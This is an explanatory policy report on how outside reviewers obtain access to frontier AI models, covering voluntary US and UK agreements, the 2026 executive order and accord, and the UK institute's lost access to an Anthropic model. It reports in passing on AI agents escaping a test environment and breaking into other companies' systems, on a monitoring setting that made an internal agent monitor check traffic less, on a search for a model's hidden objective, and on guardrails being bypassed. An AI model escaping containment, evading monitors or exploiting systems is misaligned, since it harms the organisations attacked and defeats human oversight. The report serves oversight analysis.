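# Voluntary access agreements and compulsory information powers in the review of frontier AI models

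## What a reviewer needs from a developer, and the two ways to get it

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Before they release a new model, they test it for abilities that could do serious harm, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They often let outsiders test it too, including government institutes in the United States and Britain and private organisations such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research. A reviewer is any outside body, public or private, that assesses a developer's models or safety practices. Pre-deployment access is a reviewer's use of a model before the developer releases it.

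Reviewers of AI models mostly get access because the developer agrees to give it. The law lets nuclear, drug and bank regulators demand information and enter premises without the company's consent.

### Why public information is not enough

Outsiders cannot query an unreleased model. They have only what its developer chose to write about it, usually in a system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for private audits of AI companies, that such material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test. It also does not usually let readers tell whether a result holds under other conditions, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad one.

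A developer that has worked out how its model might help someone build a chemical weapon has good reason not to publish the details. But it might also leave information out because of competition or a launch deadline, and a reader of the system card can't tell which reason explains a gap.

Waiting for a model's public release only partly solves the reviewer's problem. The public version has guardrails that hide what the model can do, and limits on the number of queries can keep a tester from reaching a statistically meaningful result, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Any harm may also have begun by then. Some models cause harm without ever being released. In July 2026, models internal to OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, an AI hosting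 company, an incident that Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

### What a reviewer may ask for

A reviewer needs the model itself, in the version that customers will get. Developers keep changing a model in the weeks before launch, so the version a reviewer tested can differ from the one released.

A reviewer may also need a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so when a model declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the ability or was only trained to refuse. A "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, lets the tester find out. CAISI, the American government's institute, stated in May 2026 that developers frequently supply it with such models.

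A reviewer also needs the developer's own test results, which show where the company has already looked and give the reviewer something to check its own findings against. Reviewers' access to these results varies a lot. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The attestation had some value, but full reports and transcripts would have let METR check the claim for itself.

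Logs and conversations with staff matter when the risk lies in how the company uses a model. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). The employee found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that METR considered the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Questioning the model would not have exposed the flaw, because it was in the monitoring.

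Finally, a reviewer needs time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, a reviewer can run its existing tests but can do little to design new ones or find out why an old one failed.

### Three depths of access

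People in the field sort access to a model into black-box, grey-box and white-box. The definitions here follow Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues.

With black-box access, a reviewer sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. The reviewer can test, for example, whether the model will write working code to exploit a known software flaw when its refusals are switched off. If the model writes the code, the answer is yes, but a failure may only mean that the reviewer asked in the wrong way, since nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

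Grey-box access adds a partial view inside the model. The reviewer might see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, see some of its internal activity, or train it further on the reviewer's own data. Seeing the probabilities helps the reviewer find out how likely a rare but dangerous answer is. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful reply once in 50,000 attempts. A black-box tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 2% chance of seeing it. A tester who can read the probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact wording directly by multiplying them word by word along the reply.

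White-box access gives a reviewer the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, along with all its internal activity and the freedom to retrain it in any way. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, also include the training data and internal development documents. Reviewers need this access for questions such as whether training has left the model with an objective that its answers don't reveal. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite an "auditing game" in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. The team with the weights and training data found it, and the team limited to ordinary queries did not. This result suggests that white-box access helps, but the winning team had the training data as well as the weights, so the weights alone may not explain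 its success. The same paper cites other work in which white-box lie detectors only weakly outperformed black-box ones. As of January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private.

Definitions of these access levels vary, so it's worth asking what a "grey-box" reviewer held. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" to mean having the logs, system prompts and records of agents' actions, but not the weights. The paper's standard example of a black-box investigator is an outside regulator who arrives after the event and needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to get deeper access.

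Goyal and colleagues tested how much deeper access to a model helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their depth of access to the audited model, the number of queries they could make and their computing capacity. When the task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, queries and computing capacity helped more than deeper access. For lie detection in four large language models, access to one internal layer gave most of the benefit. Access was decisive in the third task, which was to catch a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another.

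This suggests that a developer who won't open up the model can sometimes make up for it with more queries and computing, but not when the worry is that the developer is cheating. The audited models in two of the three tasks were small classifiers built by the researchers, so the amounts of extra querying and computing needed shouldn't be assumed to hold for frontier models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues are more sceptical of such substitutions. They argue that some hidden behaviours stay very hard to find from outside, even for a reviewer who has the full training data.

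Developers have real reasons to limit reviewers' access. An outsider can work out details of a model's architecture from word probabilities alone, and someone who steals a reviewer's password gets the same access the reviewer had. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, list seven kinds of security risk that come with outside access, from theft of the model to credentials that stay valid after the review ends. Many of these risks have practical remedies, such as letting the reviewer work in the developer's offices on the developer's machines, but they still mean that refusing access is not in itself evidence that a developer has something to hide.

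### Consent and compulsion

Access rests on consent when the reviewer gets in because the developer agreed, and on compulsion when the law obliges the developer to comply and punishes refusal. Several steps lie between a polite question and full legal control:

1. A request. The reviewer asks, and the developer can say no or not reply.
2. A memorandum of understanding, which is a written statement of intended cooperation that a court usually won't enforce. The American institute's first agreements with developers, in 2024, took this form.
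3. A contract. Both sides can now go to court over a broken promise, but the promises are whatever they negotiated. Brundage and colleagues describe most access to non-public information as the product of one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting reviews.
4. A legal demand with a penalty. This is an information power: the company must hand over documents, data or answers.
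5. A right of entry, or inspection power. Officials may go into premises or systems and look for themselves, without relying on the company to choose what to send.
6. Permanent presence on site, with inspectors who have desks in the building, as at American nuclear plants.
7. An approval requirement. Nobody may sell or use the product until the regulator has approved it, as with new drugs. The company now has to bring the evidence, because without it there is nothing to sell.

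Access arrangements are normally voluntary up to and including contracts, and compulsory beyond them. Voluntary access can still be extensive, and a developer can agree to let reviewers work on its premises. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get nearly the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly committed his company to hosting such evaluators on an ongoing basis, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has promised them employee-like access. This access would still depend on the developers' consent, which they could withdraw.

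### Four separate questions

It's tempting to rank these arrangements by how much the reviewer sees. But "access" runs together several things that can come apart.

Can the reviewer get in? This covers everything above about depth, versions, documents and time.

A reviewer also needs the developer to be truthful. A company can grant access and still hand over incomplete logs, or a copy of a system that doesn't match the one its staff use. Charnock, Williams and colleagues observe that remote evaluators may find it difficult to verify such a copy. Without a legal duty of candour, a reviewer depends on its own ability to notice such problems and on whatever the contract provides. Where an information power exists, the developer can face a separate penalty for a false answer.

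A reviewer with a publication right can release an adverse finding, meaning a conclusion that the company would prefer the public not to read, without the company's consent. Often the company has a redaction right, which lets it remove specified kinds of information first. How much the reviewer can publish then depends on how broadly those kinds are defined. When three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, the company could redact any non-public information from their report, according to Goyal and colleagues. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want a much narrower redaction right, with the evaluator keeping editorial control so that the company cannot suppress a finding just because it is unfavourable. They also mention that an exit clause could let a developer withdraw before publication.

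A regulator can stop a product that requires its approval by withholding that approval. A reviewer without the power to stop a product can only warn someone who has it, perhaps a senior manager, the developer's board or a government.

A reviewer can have excellent access to a model and still be unable to publish what it finds. In a hypothetical case, a small testing firm signs a contract with a developer and gets six weeks with an unreleased model, a version of it without refusals, the internal test reports and interviews with the safety staff. The firm finds that the model writes working malware in three attempts out of ten. In its draft announcement, the developer rates the risk as "low". The contract requires the firm to get written permission before publishing anything, including the fact that it did a review, and the developer doesn't give it. The firm had better access than almost any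 real reviewer has had, but customers who read the announcement won't learn what it found or that it did a review.

### The two government institutes

The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), called "the UK institute" below, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept its initials. It tests frontier models before and after release, with the developers' agreement. It assessed 30 of them between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues.

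Its American counterpart, the US centre, has had three names. It started in November 2023 as another AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, so "AISI" in an older document can mean either body. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Investing News Network, *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, 2025). By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, probably because a September 2026 directive replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

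Under all three names, the US centre has mainly tested models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Developers take part voluntarily, and as of May 2026 Congress had passed no law giving the centre permanent standing, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026).

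## The American memoranda of 2024 and what replaced them

On 29 August 2024 the US centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced that it had signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The public knows their contents mainly from a press release of a few paragraphs, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

According to the release, each memorandum sets up a framework for the institute to receive access to the company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also research together how to evaluate models' abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with the UK institute to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

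The wording describes a framework for receiving access, which isn't a promise to hand over every model. The institute only "plans" to provide feedback, so feedback may not be a term of the memoranda.

British involvement built on existing practice. The UK institute had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart, as FedScoop reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The two institutes had their own memorandum for such exchanges. American officials had therefore seen test results on an Anthropic model before they had any agreement with the company.

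### The unpublished texts

NIST didn't attach either memorandum to the announcement. It is unclear whether anyone has since obtained the texts under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets members of the public request federal records. The Act allows agencies to withhold companies' confidential commercial information, so even a successful request might return the texts with the important clauses redacted.

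Congress's analysts may have had little information beyond the press release. The Congressional Research Service quoted its words on access when describing the agreements in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers. The briefing added that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

If that's right, the institute had no duty to publish, but it might still have had a right to. Outsiders can't tell whether a company could veto a report, remove passages from it or keep secret that a test took place. They also can't tell whether a company had to give notice before withdrawing or could stop halfway through a test, or whether the institute then had to return what it had received. NIST's announcement doesn't define a "major" new model or specify how many days before release the institute would get access.

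These gaps matter more for a memorandum than for a contract, because no court can enforce a memorandum and developers keep to it mainly to avoid the embarrassment of breaking it. A developer might decide that its new model is only an update of the old one and skip the test. If the memorandum covers updates, the developer has broken its word, but journalists and customers can't point this out because they don't know what it promised.

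### A host without regulatory powers

The centre is part of NIST, a standards agency that develops measurement methods and publishes standards and guidance that companies may adopt. NIST has no regulatory powers, so neither it nor the centre can fine a developer, demand its documents or keep a model off the market.

In the summer of 2026 several developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published ten practices for handling cases in which an agent breaks its operator's rules during training or testing. The US centre developed them with the NSA and CISA. The practices include confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work and notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.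 Developers should also expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. All ten practices are voluntary, and NIST does not penalise developers that ignore them.

### The agreements of May 2026

NIST had presented the memoranda as building on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which also imposed reporting duties on developers. President Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, but the memoranda remained in effect. Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed the institute that June and, Tom's Hardware reported, described the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", but the testing continued.

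In May 2026 the centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, published by Axios, quotes a spokesperson as saying that these two partnerships "reflect updated MOUs", so Anthropic and OpenAI still hold memoranda. Tom's Hardware counted every major American frontier lab as a participant but left out Meta.

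CAISI gave these terms in its announcement:

- The centre evaluates models before public release and again afterwards, and does further research.
- Evaluators from other parts of government may take part. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that the centre convenes.
- The agreements support testing in classified environments.
- Their drafting leaves room to respond quickly as AI advances.

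The 2024 announcement had not mentioned the versions with reduced or removed safeguards that developers often supply. Classified testing also helps the reviewer, since officials can presumably use secret knowledge of weapons or hacking methods to design harder tests. But testers can't put classified results in a public report.

CAISI reported more than 40 evaluations but didn't break them down by developer or say how long the tests took. The count shows how active the centre was, but not how deep any one review went. The centre said the purposes of the agreements were information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding of AI within government. It didn't mention publishing results or the UK institute.

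The agreements are voluntary, but Anthropic, at least, renegotiated its memorandum while in dispute with the government. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026 after it refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were still open during the renegotiation. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A company in that position may find it hard to turn away the same government's testers. How much this affected the negotiations, if at all, isn't known.

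### From a mandatory review to a voluntary one

The day before the May announcement, news outlets reported that the White House was considering an executive order that would go much further by requiring a review of AI models before release. Tom's Hardware named Anthropic's Mythos model as the catalyst.

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand. His former AI czar, the investor David Sacks, had reportedly raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* attributes the delay to worries about American competitiveness and says the final version cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30.

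Trump signed that version in private on 2 June 2026. The text, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary review that works in steps:

1. Officials build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, and a model that does is a "covered frontier model".
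3. The developer can give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Mandatory review now appears only in a disclaimer that nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. Congress could still pass a law that requires one.

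The 30 days are a maximum. This is about as long as the European code's 20 business days, but a developer could offer the American government three days and still be within the framework.

The order also gives some detail on confidentiality, whereas the terms of the 2024 memoranda on this point remain unclear. Government access is subject to nondisclosure requirements and protections for the developer's intellectual property. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order has no provision for publishing them.

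NIST has a minor part in the review. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead it and consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, among others. The review covers only hacking, whereas the US centre also tests for biological and chemical risks.

BGR called the voluntary framework a workable starting point. The Congressional Research Service said it could help catch vulnerabilities earlier, but might leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposed that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, assess the standards.

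The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the framework. It didn't release the document, the test metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). An official said that the work had met its deadline and that talks on next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

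There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark itself secret, since a published hacking test could help attackers or let developers train their models to do well on it. That case doesn't apply to the rules on confidentiality, publication and withdrawal, which the White House could publish without revealing any test questions.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Each company committed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator will also assess it. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

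Trump called the accord "morally binding". It isn't legally binding, sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, as the National Law Review notes in *Trump’s AI Accord*. It also has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Kumari notes in *US AI accord*. The signatories acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

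The memoranda provide for a government reviewer, while the accord has each company find its own, who reports to the board. According to the National Law Review, this approach has value because other industries already accept that managers shouldn't be the only judges of their own controls. But a company can satisfy the accord without making any of the auditor's reports public. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing still plays if companies are to hire their own evaluators.

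The signatories agreed to their first deadlines when they met officials on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, as Folha de Pernambuco reported in *EUA*. By the time of the meeting, OpenAI had signed agreements with four private evaluators, which it linked to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The deadlines make it easier to notice when a company falls behind, but the accord still has no penalty for missing them.

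### A centre that depends on the White House

The US centre depends on developers' goodwill to get models and, as the events of 2026 showed, on the goodwill of whichever administration is in office.

In April the administration hired Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as the centre's director. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take the job, but he was in the post for only four days. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, attributed his departure to White House concern about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute.

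Burns's removal indicates that the administration can dismiss the head of the centre at once, and that a quarrel with one developer may be reason enough. A director who knows this might hesitate to publish a finding the White House would dislike, whether it is harsh on a favoured company or kind to one that is out of favour. The episode isn't evidence that the White House suppresses results, because nothing in these reports suggests that Burns lost the job over a finding, and in four days he had hardly had time to make one.

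Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). In November the centre still had no permanent director, and NIST's head was filling in.

By then the centre had also stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported. In August, members of Congress began asking why its public reports on AI systems had suddenly ceased. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had meanwhile urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The Associated Press did not say why the centre stopped publishing. Political pressure could explain it, but so could the loss of two directors and other staff, especially given the centre's small budget.

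In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information that CNA relayed in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

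Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press in November that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings in deference to the industry. Others think the centre might gain prominence and perhaps money from being closer to the president. Both could be true, since a better-funded centre might test more models and publish less about them.

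### Bills to give the centre a basis in law

The centre began with an executive order. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee passed eleven AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte hoped to combine them into a single bill for a possible vote in December, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Senators also left for the pre-election recess without advancing a broad AI package.

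Permanent standing would make the centre harder to abolish or reshape by order, but it wouldn't by itself oblige any developer to hand over a model. Other lawmakers want such an obligation. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published an outline under which developers would have to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

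A more detailed House bill, the American AI Security Act, would give compulsory access to the NSA rather than to the US centre. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to provide covered models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The review would last 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and deployment would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead. Gottheimer argued that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace such a review, as MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In mid-November the bill was before the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence.

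## The British institute and its loss of access in September 2026

The UK institute depends on developers' consent as much as its American counterpart does. In September 2026 it did not have access to at least one important model, for reasons that seem to have had little to do with its own work.

### The promise at Bletchley Park

The arrangement goes back to the first global AI safety summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A group of governments and leading developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, agreed there that governments would help test the next generation of models before and after release. They recorded this in a statement by the summit's chair, which was not legally binding and set no penalty for a developer that refused.

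Putting the promise into practice was slow. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that developers wanted to know which tests the institute would run, how long they would take and what would happen if it found a risk. In April Politico reported that most leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had still not given the institute models before release. Some of this delay may have been innocent, since the institute was only a few months old and the companies' questions were reasonable.

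In May 2024 the MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took a harder view. In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), they asked the next government to name any developer that had refused pre-release access and to report the developer's justification. Labour won the general election weeks later, and its government doesn't appear to have published any such list.

Such a list would have been awkward for the institute, because it would then have had to request the next models from the companies it had just embarrassed.

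By the time the committee's report came out, practice was already improving. The institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it that June.

### What the institute has in writing

Anthropic and OpenAI signed their memoranda of August 2024 with the American institute only. People often assume that they also signed with the British one, an easy mistake because the two bodies then shared a name and the American institute planned to involve the British one in its feedback to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who described the British test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as earlier work that the American agreement would build on.

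So the American memoranda gave the UK institute no right of access to either company's models. The British government has its own memoranda with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025), but these are broad statements of cooperation that cover the institute's work alongside subjects such as public services and economic growth. Google DeepMind also announced a memorandum with the institute itself in December 2025, for joint safety research.

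None of this amounts to a published testing agreement. The institute refers to "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers", without specifying whether each arrangement is a signed document, an exchange of emails or an informal practice. No public document appears to set out, for each developer, which models the institute receives, how long before release it gets them or how much notice the company must give before ending access. As with the American memoranda, outsiders therefore can't tell whether a developer that withholds a model has broken an agreement.

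### Warnings in the summer of 2026

British officials had reason to worry about access before September. In June the American government imposed export restrictions that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew both worldwide. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the UK institute had been able to test the two models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a transcript of the exchange. The American government had lifted the restrictions by 30 June, but it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 only to a limited group of approved American organisations.

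On 8 July Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and trade, said to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, that the United States had delayed British access to advanced models in recent weeks. Narayan replied that Britain should build leverage by first securing enough of the technology it can't make, then spreading its purchases over more suppliers, and finally developing its own products in selected areas (transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). His examples were mostly about chips, which Britain can buy from several companies. The strategy fits the institute's problem less well, because a safety tester who loses access to one company's model can't make up for it by testing another's.

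Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, gave a blunter warning in a press release from the same month, *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*. She said that without a realistic plan Britain risked having its access to technologies like AI cut off at the whim of its partners. In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the latest AI.

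### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, for approved partners only. It presented the model as its most advanced in cybersecurity and the life sciences, two areas where the institute looks for dangerous abilities. The institute didn't get to test it. This was public by 9 September, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model.

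According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. If Politico's 2024 report was right, this claim can't be true of the whole period since Bletchley, but it may well be true since mid-2024.

Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* relayed the Financial Times's account in Russian. Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper, but had said the week before that it was coordinating with the American government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. A British government source told the newspaper that national security officials feared the institute would stop getting the most advanced models. Some officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at Washington's request, though nobody had confirmed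 this.

On 7 September Byrne wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, complaining that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months and that the date now offered fell in a parliamentary recess. He did not raise Mythos 5.1 in that letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026). De Zoete addressed it in a letter to Byrne later that month, quoted in part in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", and that the institute was in daily conversation with Anthropic and other developers.

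On this account, Anthropic hadn't singled out the institute, because it had given the model to nobody abroad. But de Zoete didn't say who had decided to keep the model inside the United States, or why a government tester should be treated like any other foreign organisation. The institute had tested Anthropic's earlier models before any customers had them, so the lack of foreign customers doesn't by itself explain why the institute couldn't test this one.

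The loss was partial. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release the previous week.

### The White House request

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until American authorities had reviewed them. Unnamed sources told Politico that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) repeats a senior American official's explanation to Politico that the developers were American and that Washington followed the same policy with "every new frontier model that comes out".

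The official's remark is hard to reconcile with the institute's having tested GPT-6 Astra before release at the start of the same month. The policy may have been newer or less consistent than the official suggested. Alternatively, it may only have required American testers to go first. If so, they finished with Astra early enough for the British to test it too, and the British would have lost access when too little time remained before launch.

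A rule that only sets the order of review can still greatly reduce a tester's access. A tester that waits for another government's review loses days from a period that may last only a week or two. If the review finishes on launch day, the tester gets no pre-release access, even though nobody has refused it anything. It can then query the public version of a model such as Opus 5.5 like any other customer, but it couldn't query Mythos 5.1, which only approved American organisations could use.

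A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, in an article that Business Standard carried. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House responded immediately. In its statement, the British government called the country a world leader in AI security and said the institute was working closely with the American government and both companies, but it didn't address the request.

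The news was awkward for Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister that summer. He had spent the week at the United Nations in New York proposing that the institute take a leading role in international AI safety.

### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Developers could now give the British government early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to a Reuters summary published in The Business Times as *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Spokespersons for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to Reuters. The Telegraph credited the reversal to lobbying by Narayan, who now attended cabinet.

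Narayan spoke in London the next day. He said the government had worked with the United States and the developers over several weeks "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, including at a gathering of AI companies that King Charles hosted in Scotland. He said the institute's scientists were now evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The reports of the White House request named Anthropic and OpenAI, not Google. The test of Gemini 4 Argon therefore shows that the institute was receiving a new American model, but not that those two companies had resumed deliveries. Narayan didn't say whether his scientists had ever received Mythos 5.1. When Bloomberg asked how long any agreement with Washington would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according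 to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He added that he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest models.

Named officials have confirmed only part of this story. De Zoete wrote that Mythos 5.1 had stayed inside the United States, and Narayan said publicly that his government had negotiated with Washington to keep its access. Reports of the request, the office that made it and its withdrawal all come from unnamed sources. These sources are fairly good, since an American official defended the request to one news organisation and a British official confirmed it to another. Narayan's account also makes little sense unless something had put the institute's access at risk.

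The least well supported claim is that Washington's request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents this as fact, but the Financial Times had only an unconfirmed suspicion from unnamed British officials. The suspicion is plausible given what emerged two weeks later, but Anthropic might also have limited the launch to American organisations on its own initiative, since the restrictions of June gave it good reason to be careful about foreign users.

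### Losing access without a quarrel

Discussions of voluntary access usually focus on the danger that a developer will deny future access to a reviewer that finds something embarrassing. Some of the facts in this case are consistent with that. The institute had recently described what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, and a member of the Lords said in June that the institute had found ways around the guardrails of Fable 5.

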